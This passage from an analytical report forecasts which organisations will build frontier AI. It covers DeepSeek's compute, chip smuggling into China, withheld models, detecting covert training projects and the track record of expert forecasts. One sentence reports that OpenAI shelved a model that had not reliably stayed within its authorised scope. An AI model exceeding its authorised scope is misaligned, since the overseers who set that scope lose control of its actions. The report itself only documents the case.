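- Chips that buyers obtain outside official channels, mostly Nvidia chips that smugglers bring into China.

Outsiders know least about military programmes. Strider, a company that sells intelligence about foreign risks, found in its *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres had documented ties to the army, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. It also reports that some new data centres already serve military applications. But an army can use these data centres to run existing models without training its own, so the ties show who could help a military frontier project but don't establish that one exists.

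### DeepSeek

The investment behind DeepSeek began before the company existed, though people often cite it as proof that a competitor can appear from nowhere. Its parent, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that used AI for trading. In 2021, before the United States restricted such exports, High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the spin-off of DeepSeek to May 2023, two months before its formal founding. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek because outside investors saw no business model.

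DeepSeek published a good deal before the panic. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, introduced multi-head latent attention, which cuts the working memory a model needs for each request by about 93 percent. American laboratories noticed this work. In August 2024, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) described DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 A100s. Its engineers had roughly halved the construction cost and reached 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 systems on less than 60 percent of the power.

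V3 followed in December. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The company warned that this figure left out earlier research and experiments.

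On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and headlines presented the $6 million as the price of catching up with OpenAI. By 27 January, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in the United States, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion of its value in a single day (CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). Only a week before R1, the Commerce Department had published an ambitious plan to control the spread of AI around the world (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025), and in those seven days American policy went from extreme confidence to self-doubt.

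Commentators then disagreed about how much hardware DeepSeek had. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, said on television that it had about 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also estimated around 50,000 chips, but thought that only about 10,000 were H100s, with another 10,000 H800s and apparently H20s for the rest. The H20 is a much weaker chip for the Chinese market that performs about 15 percent as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the total is roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents, half of Wang's figure. Patel and colleagues put the cost of all DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion. That is nearly 300 times the headline number, but the two are compatible because DeepSeek's number covered only one training run.

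The training run DeepSeek reported for V3 is also plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the model's size and training data and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The estimate supports DeepSeek's account of the final run but doesn't cover its other spending.

R1's cost was more contentious. The January paper gave no figure for compute, and Patel and colleagues took the omission as a sign that DeepSeek had more chips than it wanted to admit. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train a first version of the model and about 80 hours to train R1, and that creating training data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 percent of V3's compute, or $295,000 at $2 per chip-hour. These figures weaken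 the suspicion but don't remove it, because they leave out the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model.

Forecasters failed to anticipate DeepSeek mainly because they did not weigh efficiency. An A100 performs about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the cluster in the August 2024 paper could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent of its peak, almost four times what V3 needed. Anyone who had read the paper could have concluded that DeepSeek had the chips for a model like V3, even without knowing about its H800s and H100s.

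V3's small compute budget wasn't far from the trend either. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual estimate. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 2.8-fold a year, matching GPT-4 in December 2024 should have taken about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the fourfold rate that Patel and colleagues quote, it should have taken 1.8 × 10²⁴. V3 used an amount between the two and was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, but not astonishingly. In *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee on China, Chan explains that Chinese laboratories became so good at using compute efficiently because they had less of it, and far less capital, than their American competitors and had to make up for it with better algorithms and engineering.

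R1 came about four months after OpenAI announced o1, the reasoning model it resembled. Patel and colleagues attribute the speed to the method being new, when reinforcement learning on top of an existing model was bringing large gains for little compute. They expected the gap to widen as the leaders scaled the method up. On average, the best open-weight models in 2026 have also lagged by about four months, so the gap has not widened on that measure.

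### What gives hidden effort away

Satellite images and building permits work best for large sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched satellite images of the county until they noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. This search needed a lead, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that some sites are too obscure for any news report or database to mention. Many of these draw less than 100 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though Epoch AI looked only for large sites.

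Images also can't show who is using a site. Colossus 1 presumably looked much the same from the air before and after Anthropic rented it from xAI, although the deal roughly halved xAI's compute and greatly increased Anthropic's.

Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw a high, steady load, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. A power contract is more useful when it names an AI developer as the customer, but a developer that rents its compute doesn't need to sign one.

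Job postings can reveal an AI effort that has no customers. DeepSeek advertised on Chinese job sites that recruits would have access to tens of thousands of AI chips with no limits on their use, which showed roughly how large its ambitions were. Forecasters seldom check such sites. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings, but it covers Anthropic and OpenAI, which are already known to be building frontier models. Postings also reveal little about a small company that recruits privately. FutureSearch puts Safe Superintelligence's staff at around 50 and could publicly confirm only two as former senior employees of the three leading laboratories.

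Company filings are the most reliable source, because misleading investors is illegal, but they often come late. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed its 2025 compute bill and its $518 billion of commitments after outsiders had spent years estimating such figures. High-Flyer never had to file anything comparable. Suppliers' records and filings help fill the gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

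Leaks are often the fastest source of information and the least reliable. Most of the early figures for OpenAI's revenue came from leaks, including the $70 billion that later fell to $50 billion. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know the secret and with its importance. A project with thousands of engineers, suppliers and builders is therefore hard to keep secret, but a laboratory of 50 people may stay hidden.

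### Smuggled chips

Researchers on smuggling combine court documents, journalism and online advertisements. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that the United States bars from export to China. Sellers of complete servers who stated their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips. Sellers described using foreign shell companies and relabelling shipments as tea or toys. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites journalists who spoke to people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers who learned of coming inspections copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

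Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses such evidence to estimate a total in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say have left legitimate channels, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. About 141,000 of these are in a scheme that American prosecutors allege against employees of the server maker Supermicro, and about 111,000 appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China. It then divides by the share of smuggling that it estimates has come to light, 25 percent with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It bases the 25 percent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

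The second route multiplies the number of Chinese dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000) and adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents from the first route and 700,000 from the second. Combining them gives 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations use some of the same cases. Earlier estimates were a little lower. CNAS put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents.

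By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute and roughly matched xAI's whole fleet. But much of the visible trade is in small orders. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, whereas a frontier training run needs a great many chips working together in a few places.

Smuggling probably doesn't change which Chinese developers have the means. China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, and the top of the range brings it to 2.8 million, about 50% more. Dividing China's projected 2027 compute equally among six developers gave each a largest run of about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That projection already allowed for some smuggling, and raising it by half increases each developer's largest run to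 2.6 × 10²⁷, still below the 3.5 × 10²⁷ that a follower would need. Uneven division matters more, because a developer with two-fifths of the 2027 compute could pass that threshold with a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, without any extra smuggling.

Epoch AI leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting them was generally legal until the American licence rule of November, and the chips were just as invisible to anyone who counted only those inside China.

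### Models held back from release

After American export rules led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the best available model for web development was the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which Axios reported was second only to Fable on Arena's ranking for that work. A forecaster who counted only available models would have recorded a Chinese lead that was due entirely to the export rules.

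OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It shelved the model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Public rankings in October therefore showed the older GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's best. The distortion was small, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, at most seven weeks after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

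Longer delays would matter more, and Axios suggests the June episode may make American companies wary of showing their strongest models. If the leaders regularly kept their best models private for six months, public rankings would understate their lead by about 7 points on Epoch AI's index. A rule that compares followers with the best *released* model would then admit more developers than its author intended, though a forecaster could still use it.

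Some people suspect that Chinese developers also hold back strong models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that they "have things privately that are really, really good", but offered no evidence. Chinese start-ups have mostly won users and attention by publishing their models soon after training, so a hidden Chinese model is more likely to belong to a state laboratory than to Moonshot or Z.AI.

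Keeping a model private also has disadvantages for the developer. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a company that uses AI to automate its own research and wants to hide its progress. The company might need customers' interactions to keep improving its models, and it would have to keep the secret from foreign intelligence agencies as well as journalists.

FutureSearch's median date for Safe Superintelligence's first frontier model is April 2031, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. If those limits are the 10th and 90th percentiles, the implied chance by December 2028 is about 20 percent. FutureSearch also expects the company to have 0.29 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2028, with a range of 0.06 to 1.09. At the chip efficiency Dean expected for 2027, the median would power about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the top of the range about 2 million. A follower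 needs around a million, and Safe Superintelligence could use its whole fleet for training. The 20 percent estimate is therefore believable but probably a little high, since the company reaches a million only in the upper half of the forecast range. The fact that it has released no models should hardly affect the estimate, because it would probably release nothing even if it were close to the frontier.

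### What silence is worth

If a developer's hidden programme would normally leave traces, finding none is evidence that there is no programme. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an organisation has a 10 percent chance of running a hidden programme, and that outsiders would have had a 70 percent chance of finding it by now. Of 1,000 such organisations, 100 would have a programme, and outsiders would have found 70 of those. Of the 930 that still appear inactive, 30 would have a programme, so finding nothing lowers the forecaster's estimate from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

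In general, if *p* is the prior probability that a programme exists and *d* is the chance that a search would detect it if it does, the probability that it exists after a search finds nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The formula assumes that searchers never report a programme that doesn't exist. The numbers here are invented.

| Chance of detection | Remaining probability, 10% prior | Remaining probability, 30% prior |
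|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4% |
| 70% | 3% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% |
| 25% | 8% | 24% |
| 10% | 9% | 28% |

If a hidden programme has a 25 percent chance of being detected, which is Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, then finding no evidence of it lowers the probability that it exists only from 10 percent to 8 percent. Forecasters who say there is "no evidence" of a hidden programme should therefore first say how likely anyone was to find evidence if the programme existed.

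The chance of detection also depends on how long a programme has been running. If outsiders would find 70 percent of programmes within two years, and had the same chance each month of finding one that was still hidden, they would find only 14 percent within three months. So a lack of reports by December is almost no evidence against a programme having started in September.

Adding more sources helps less than it seems to, because a careful organisation tends to evade all of them at once. Suppose satellites find 40 percent of hidden programmes, and job postings and leaks find 30 percent each. If the three sources are independent, together they find 71 percent. But suppose half the programmes are careful, and each source has only a 10 percent chance of finding any one of them. To keep the same averages, the chances for the other half must be 70, 50 and 50 percent. If the sources are independent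 within each half, together they now find only 60 percent. About nine in ten of the programmes they miss are careful ones, which the same sources are unlikely to find later.

A forecaster can also look for the wrong evidence, as American analysts did when they expected China to build a plutonium bomb and it tested a uranium one in 1964. Someone who watches only for giant data centres will underestimate a developer that needs fewer chips.

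### Would anyone notice a covert frontier project?

Researchers who study how countries could verify an international agreement on AI have started to estimate *d*. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection depends most on a site's size. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because they need large cooling towers or chiller plants that look odd on a small building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis. They also say that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents,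 though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

A government could perhaps power a hidden site without using the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers underwater sites, which satellites can't easily watch, but it is unclear whether anyone could build them large enough to train a frontier model.

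The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has made the most specific estimate of a covert project's size, quoted in a comment on its *Additional research for Plan A*. It estimates that if the United States and China made a deal and China secretly began diverting chips a year beforehand, China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The commenter gives the median covert project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The AI Futures researchers say that their intuitions differed and that they remain very uncertain.

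Two summaries of the same plan are more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and Rodriguez and Cox say about 99 percent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Both describe one group's work, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also assume that both governments would open chipmakers' customer records and admit inspectors, which forecasters can't count on in 2026.

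The AI Futures scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. A covert project with 1.5 million would have less than 1 percent of the total and far less compute than the leaders, but more than the million that a follower would need for 100 days. It could still train a model within a year of the best.

AI research is harder to detect than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers worked out about half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and he knows of no method that could reliably find clusters that small. He thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a project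 aiming for the frontier must eventually run large experiments, which are easier to notice.

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find a covert project. He estimates that the researchers who matter probably number in the tens of thousands, few enough that a few people's decisions could expose a secret. He cites the American securities regulator as a model. It gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining such human sources with inspections, infrared images and records from companies that supply data-centre equipment.

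The target for nuclear safeguards is a rough ceiling for *d*. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for about a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. The agency has legal powers, decades of experience and regular access to the sites, whereas nobody inspects AI data centres for hidden training runs.

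The right value of *d* for a forecast about December 2028 depends on how a covert project gets its compute. A million H100-equivalents would need 0.55 to 1.1 gigawatts, at least 50 times the size at which satellites reliably detect a site. If a government built a new site that large, outsiders would probably find it, and a *d* of 90 percent would reduce a 10 percent prior to 1 percent. But a government could also take over part of a known data centre, and then only the staff there would know what the chips were doing. The chance of a leak within two years might be 25 to 50 percent, which would reduce the same prior to only 5 to 8 percent.

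## Asking experts, forecasters and markets

Some factors that decide who reaches the frontier are not in any document, such as how long Safe Superintelligence's investors will wait for a product, or whether the US government will one day want its own laboratory. A forecaster can ask other people about these. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. Surveys, forecasting websites and betting markets serve a similar purpose with less structure.

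### Choosing a method

In a survey, many people answer the same questions separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* comes from a panel that answers new questions every month. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Surveys are cheap to repeat, so they are useful for tracking changes in opinion. But respondents can't ask what a question means, and most won't spend long on it.

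Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator collects anonymous estimates, shows the group everyone's answers and reasons, and asks for new estimates, usually for several rounds until the group roughly agrees. Anonymity stops the most senior person from setting the answer. When experts have good reasons to differ, the pressure to agree makes the final number look more certain than any of them is.

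The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi that does not seek consensus. Participants research the question and write down a private estimate, see one another's numbers and discuss them, then estimate again in private. The facilitator averages the final answers. The protocol suits difficult questions where data is scarce and a small group of knowledgeable people is available. Adding participants beyond about 12 improves accuracy only slightly.

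On Metaculus and similar platforms, people can revise their forecasts as news arrives, and accurate forecasters earn better scores. In prediction markets, traders bet money instead. They buy a share that pays, say, $1 if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. Both work best when the answer comes soon and the rules for deciding it are unambiguous. Markets do badly over ten years because traders' money is tied up until the end. At 4 percent interest, a dollar due in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so even a certain event could trade at 68 cents unless the market pays interest on deposits.

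A forecast for December 2028 therefore suits a platform, provided the question uses a criterion like the one-year lag with a named reference model. For 2036, a small IDEA panel makes more sense. Nobody can score its members' forecasts for ten years, so the forecaster should collect their reasons along with their numbers.

### A workshop on a government project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes what is probably the most careful elicitation on who will build advanced AI, a workshop held in 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The organisers listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on American AI policy who had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.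 They met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol.

Participants had to estimate the probability that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, which the organisers call AIR-10. With such a system, leading teams working on algorithms would make as much progress in one week as they would in ten weeks without modern AI. In principle, judges could test this by comparing teams that have the system with teams that lack modern AI, without knowing which was which. Probably nobody will run that test, so the fallback is the opinion of a panel of AI experts.

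A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to use as it wished. A law requiring companies to hand over copies of their strongest models would not be enough. Participants also had to assume that someone in the United States would build AIR-10 by the end of 2035.

To give participants a base rate, the organisers sorted 35 past American innovations into five overlapping groups and calculated the share in each group whose development the government had led. The shares were 23 percent for past AI developments, 40 percent for general-purpose technologies, 57 percent for technologies with both civilian and military uses, 63 percent for ambitious goals in science and engineering, and 78 percent for megaprojects. Participants could weight the groups in an interactive tool, which gave 59 percent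 with equal weights, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88.

Some of these classifications depend on the date chosen. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane without a government project, but in the early 1940s American manufacturers built most of their aircraft to fill government orders. Of the participants who said which group had influenced them, more named megaprojects than any other, but megaprojects are a doubtful guide to AI. The group includes only projects that cost more than 0.1 percent of American GDP, about $30 billion today. Few private companies could spend that much in the past, but Anthropic and OpenAI now can, so a high cost no longer implies that a government will have to pay.

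Participants' final estimates averaged 34 percent, with forecasters averaging 28 percent and policy experts 40. The average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. The organisers defined this interval as the range in which a perfectly rational forecaster with all available information would probably put the answer. Participants also split their total among five forms that a government-led project could take. The last column of the table is a judgement about what each form would mean for a list of frontier developers.

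| Form of project | Average probability | Would it add a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% | Possibly, if they merge |
| One company works under a voluntary contract | 9% | No |
| A government laboratory does all the work | 4% | Yes |
| Government takes over a company's project midway | 4% | It would replace an existing one |
| Government compels a company to do the work | 3% | No |

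Most of the 34 percent therefore involves companies that are already on the list. Four participants thought that the government would rather not pick a winner, which favours a consortium, and four pointed out that government laboratories are far behind in compute and especially in talent. The workshop supports perhaps a 5 to 10 percent chance of a new American state developer by 2035, counting some consortiums that merge. This estimate assumes that AIR-10 arrives by then, and it covers only projects that come first, so it excludes a government laboratory that finishes six months behind, even though that laboratory would still be a frontier developer.

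The workshop hardly changed anybody's mind. The organisers report that estimates changed little on average, and participants' first estimates predicted their last ones with an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for 90 percent of the variation. R² alone wouldn't rule out a shift, because it would be 1 if everyone had gone up by ten points. The average width of the intervals went from 48.9 to 50.1 points. Eight of the 11 participants wrote that the historical data had made them raise their estimates, but their final answers matched their first answers more closely than the ones they gave after seeing the data, so some probably drifted back during the discussion.

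Hours of discussion with well-informed people did show two of the sceptics that they had been too certain. These two, who gave the lowest final estimates, widened their intervals from 2–16 percent to 0–35 percent and from 0–25 percent to 1–40 percent.

### Why Metaculus gave 13 percent

When the organisers wrote their report, Metaculus forecasters gave a 13 percent chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI". That figure probably came from the Metaculus question *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), which stood at 15 percent for governments and 76 percent for for-profit groups in July 2025.

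Different definitions could explain most of the gap. On Metaculus, forecasters choose a type of research group, and a private company working under a government contract still counts as a for-profit group. Removing the contractor and the compelled company from the workshop's 34 percent leaves 22 percent. Treating the consortium as private companies too leaves 8 percent. Metaculus' 13 percent lies between these figures, so the two groups of forecasters may hardly have disagreed.

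Other differences probably matter less, and some have the opposite effect. The workshop covered only systems first built in the United States, while Metaculus would also count a Chinese state project, which should raise its figure. Several workshop participants expected the government to ignore AIR-10 but pay attention to later, more dramatic systems, which would make a state project more likely for transformative AI. But workshop participants saw historical data that pointed to 59 percent, and Metaculus users may not have seen anything similar.

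In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) gave a government project a 10 percent chance of building the first artificial general intelligence. In October 2026, with 97 forecasters, the figure was 11 percent. Metaculus users nevertheless expect more government activity than this suggests. On Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters put the chance of a takeover before 2029 at 20 percent. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the launch of a crash programme towards general intelligence, in the style of the Manhattan or Apollo projects, was February 2028. Forecasters evidently think that a government may well start such a project but that a company will probably build general intelligence first.

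### How forecasts about developers turned out

The Brier score is the simplest way to score a probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

Forecasts on two resolved Metaculus questions did very well by this measure. On the question by dschwarz and will_aldred, forecasters gave an 83 percent chance that China would have a frontier laboratory before 2026. It resolved as "yes", for a Brier score of (0.83 − 1)², or about 0.03. On the question by PeterWildeford, they gave an 85 percent chance that a non-democracy would have a frontier laboratory. It also resolved as "yes", for a score of about 0.02.

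These two successes overlap, because a laboratory in China is also a laboratory in a non-democracy. The forecasters also implicitly gave only about two percentage points to the possibility that another non-democracy would have a frontier laboratory while China didn't. Officially, that was the situation for almost nine months, because the non-democracy question resolved first, probably because of Abu Dhabi's Falcon. The forecasters correctly predicted that a non-democracy would have a frontier laboratory, but they seem to have expected China to be the first.

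Forecasters also estimated how many frontier laboratories there would be on 31 December 2025. In November 2025 the estimate from 67 forecasters on the question by dschwarz and colleagues was six, and a parallel market on Manifold stood at 6.5 in December. An official count is hard to find, but a rough one is possible because Manifold's list of qualifying laboratories from 2023 suggests a cut-off near a tenth of the largest training run. If Grok 4 still held the record at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cut-off at the end of 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

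OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta all had enough compute to pass the threshold within days and almost certainly did. Microsoft was a borderline case, since the chips that trained MAI-1-preview could have performed about enough operations to reach it in 100 days. DeepSeek's V3 was far below it, at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That gives five or six laboratories, plus any Chinese developer that had trained a much larger model without publishing its compute. The forecast was therefore about right, though the total had changed little since April 2023, when four laboratories qualified.

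Forecasting which company will have the best model is harder, except shortly before the result. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) opened in December 2024, when OpenAI led the Chatbot Arena ranking, and closed in November 2025 with Google first. The final crowd forecast gave Google a 93 percent chance, but this was easy to predict by then because Google was already leading on 10 November, four days before the result. Assuming in December 2024 that the leader would stay the same would have given the wrong answer. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* has the same weakness, because it ranks companies on models, data, compute, talent and automated research mostly as they stand today.

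Expert surveys have tended to underrate the best models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the error was smaller than it looks. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the four leading models at the time of the survey had already solved three between them.

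The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests. But in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was basically right on tests of research engineering and mathematics and fairly close on tests of computer use and software repair. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cyber-security skills. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents ignored the existing trend, and that others overestimated how reluctant developers would be to publish high scores on such a test.

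Forecasts of scores matter only indirectly here, because a criterion based on a one-year lag depends on the gap between leaders and followers. People who underrate the leaders probably underrate the followers too, since followers copy the leaders' methods. Still, a panel that missed the best model's score by 20 points one year ahead shouldn't be confident in its forecasts for Z.AI or Mistral two years ahead.

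Forecasting platforms have earned most of their reputation on short-term questions. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus compared forecasting bots with professional forecasters on 297 questions that would be settled between January and May. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a public offering by mid-March. A good score on such questions is weak evidence of accuracy about 2028 and almost no evidence of accuracy about 2036.

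### Three forecasts still open

Metaculus users are also forecasting how many new laboratories will become leading ones within two years of their founding, in *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024). The first 24 forecasters gave 49 percent to none or one, 36 percent to two or three, and 15 percent to four or more. Using the middle of each range gives an expected total of about two. In November 2025 "two or three" briefly led at 45 percent, but in June 2026 "none or one" was ahead again at 50 percent.

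The estimate of two may be too low. If the 13 developers that have raised $1 billion in one round since the start of 2025 succeed at the base rate of 20 to 25 percent, about three will come near the best within two years. "Leading" may also require only a training run within a factor of 100 of the record. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do that in three months or less, for about $43 million at $2 an hour. Nearly every new laboratory with a billion dollars could afford this, so the count would depend mostly on how many trained a large language model and disclosed the compute.

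The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks separately about American and other developers in its question on a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. Its *Forecasted Questions* gives the December 2025 consensus as 81 percent for an American developer and 55 percent for one elsewhere.

OpenAI and Google probably had enough compute for such a run by the end of 2025, so the remaining doubt about the American half mostly concerns disclosure. The 55 percent seems a little high. If six Chinese developers had split China's 1.9 million H100-equivalents equally at the end of 2025, and each had used a quarter of its share for one run, each run could have used about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese developer would have to more than triple that to publish a model by 31 May 2027, while American export controls are tightening. It could do so by getting a larger share of the chips or using more of them for one run, so the chance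 isn't remote.

The oddest forecast was on Manifold, where traders in April 2025 gave a 90 percent chance that a new laboratory would have a model in first place, or alone in second, before 2028. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft didn't count as new. Traders were probably still impressed by DeepSeek's R1, which had come out three months earlier. As of December 2026, the best candidate, Moonshot, is well behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. With a year left, 90 percent now looks far too high.

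### Forecasts after 25 years

Almost nobody has tested expert forecasts over ten years or more, the period a long-range forecast of AI developers would cover. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, is a rare exception. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

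Forecasters who said they had worked on the subject professionally counted as specialists, and the rest as generalists. The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods; lower scores are better.

| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 13 in 1988, 34 in 1997 | 34 in 1997 |
| Specialists among them | 4 in 1988, 11 in 1997 | 9 |
| Cases | 42 | 40 |
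| Changes within 25 years | 5 (12%) | 9 (23%) |
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score from always giving the true base rate | About 0.08 | About 0.13 |

The base-rate row is a demanding comparison because it uses the number of countries that changed, which nobody could have known in 1988. On proliferation, specialists' errors were less than half as large as the base rate's, and generalists' errors were about a quarter smaller than the base rate's. Specialists did better mainly because they were better at telling apart the countries that would build a bomb and those that wouldn't. On borders, both groups' errors were about a quarter smaller than the base rate's, and the small difference between the groups could easily be chance. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast with each extra year for borders as for proliferation.

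The evidence is thin. The five nuclear changes involve only India, Pakistan and North Korea, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists. Tetlock and colleagues' main test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, although a forecaster's 5-, 10- and 25-year answers for Pakistan are closely related. In a second analysis, time and expertise together explained only 5 percent of the variation in scores. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples, crude measures of expertise and rushed answers, as most respondents judged all the countries on the nuclear list in about an hour.

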